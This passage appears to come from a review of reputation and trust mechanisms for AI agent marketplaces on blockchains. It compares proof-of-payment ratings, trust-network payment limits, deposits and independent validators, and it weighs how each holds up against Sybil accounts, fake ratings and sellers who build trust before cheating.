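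*Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) proposes that agents prove selected facts, such as their audit score or the fact that a real person is behind them, without revealing all their dealings. If an issuer gave each person only one credential, and a market accepted only one agent name per credential, those names would come close to Friedman and Resnick's irreplaceable names. These limits would also restrict firms that have good reasons to run many agents.

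### Proof of payment and better averages

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a verified interaction, such as an x402 payment from the reviewer to the agent. This would exclude anyone who has never paid the agent, but an operator could still rate its own agent by paying itself, since the money would return to it. If a marketplace kept 5% of each payment, a fake rating based on a $1 deal would cost about five cents, which is nearly twenty times the current cost on Base but still very little. Proof of payment also does not show that the reviewer is telling the truth about the work.

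Xiong and colleagues also recommend fixed scales for each tag, a median or trimmed average, and a limit on each reviewer's influence (one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times). These changes would stop a single extreme value from ruining a score. But a median protects only against a minority of false ratings, and flagged reviewers wrote more than 90% of the ratings on two of the three blockchains. A limit per reviewer also does little if each Sybil counts as a separate reviewer, so they want to apply the limit to each group of accounts with a common funder, which would give attackers a reason to fund their accounts separately.

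Other proposals penalise short records or require deposits. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* gives half weight to a score based on one rating and full weight only from 1,024 ratings. This puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, while a cheat on Base could buy 1,024 ratings for less than $3. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, one contributor suggested that every identity post a deposit and that those who vouch for an agent lose money if it misbehaves. This would make Sybils more expensive to create, but an operator would get its deposits back unless somebody could show that it cheated.

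### Limits on influence through trust networks

AgentValve, designed by Zhang, Luo and Kate, limits how much buyers can lose to Sybils instead of trying to identify them. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to agents it has dealt with. A buyer can pay a seller only if enough unused trust connects them, either directly or through other agents.

Suppose a buyer trusts agent B up to $10 and B trusts a seller up to $5. The buyer can then pay the seller up to $5 through B. A $5 payment reserves $5 of trust on each link, so nobody else can rely on the same trust while the deal is open. If the buyer is satisfied, the reservation ends and the buyer gains a direct link to the seller worth the amount it paid. If the buyer reports a failure, each link permanently loses $5 of trust.

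A cheat's Sybils can extend each other any amount of trust, but every payment from an honest agent to a Sybil must cross a link from the honest agents to the Sybils. At any moment, honest agents therefore cannot lose more than the total trust on those links. EigenTrust limits Sybil rings in a similar way, but it limits a score instead of the money at risk. In tests with up to 10,000 Sybils, the possible loss stayed at the same limit, while under two simpler rules that counted everyone's feedback it grew in proportion to the number of Sybils.

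Newcomers need a first link. A new seller can buy one from a few agents that the system trusts in advance, for a fee equal to the trust it receives. A cheat that returns under a new name has to pay again. Friedman and Resnick considered a similar entry fee.

Malicious buyers can attack the system by falsely reporting failures, which destroys trust between honest agents. To do this through ordinary payments, they must first pay honest agents, which builds trust from the buyers' accounts towards those agents. If a path can have at most ten links, each dollar they pay to honest agents can destroy at most $9 of trust. They may lose less than that dollar, because they may receive useful services or a refund.

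The limit applies only at a given moment, so a patient sleeper can still profit. A seller that completes a hundred $1 orders for a satisfied buyer earns $100 of direct trust and can then cheat that buyer on a $100 order. Zhang, Luo and Kate also note that if a buyer doesn't discover a fraud before the feedback deadline, the system restores the trust and the seller can cheat again. A malicious buyer can also block other people's trade by repeatedly reserving trust and letting the deadline pass.

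The larger practical problem may be a lack of connections between agents. The researchers built a test network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions and sampled 100 possible payments. Under any routing rules, 44 of these would fail because there was too little trust between buyer and seller, and the most permissive setting tested allowed 50. In a denser artificial network of 8,192 agents, the same setting allowed every sampled payment. Each common payment would also cost about $0.04 to $0.21 in fees at Ethereum's prices, which is a lot for small purchases, though a cheaper blockchain would reduce the fees.

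### Independent validation

A validator can provide evidence about the work itself, which a payment record lacks. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes an escrow in which the client deposits the fee, the provider submits its work, and only an evaluator can mark the job as completed. The evaluator's decision could also feed into a reputation record. Unlike the mediator in Ng and Shen's market, the evaluator has to judge quality, and a careless or corrupt evaluator can release the fee for worthless work.

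The validation registry has a similar weakness. In Ethereum's specification, the agent's owner or operator requests the check and names the validator, so a dishonest seller could name a second account of its own. Buyers can ignore validators they don't know, but they must then decide which validators to trust. The specification leaves payments and penalties for validators to other systems. Ethereum's *ERC-8126* proposes outside verification that gives each agent a risk score from 0 to 100. Buyers could trust that score only as far as they trust the verifier.

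*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests assigning validators at random and having others check their work. The system would also keep a separate record for each type of task and note how thorough each check was. In the paper's example, one agent has done 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, judged by automated tests, and another has done 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, judged by expert reviewers. The system would choose the second agent for a new security audit, despite its much shorter record. Chishti and colleagues have not tested the design. Separate records would also make an agent start again as a newcomer whenever it offers a new kind of work, and they do not specify how large a deposit it should then have to post.
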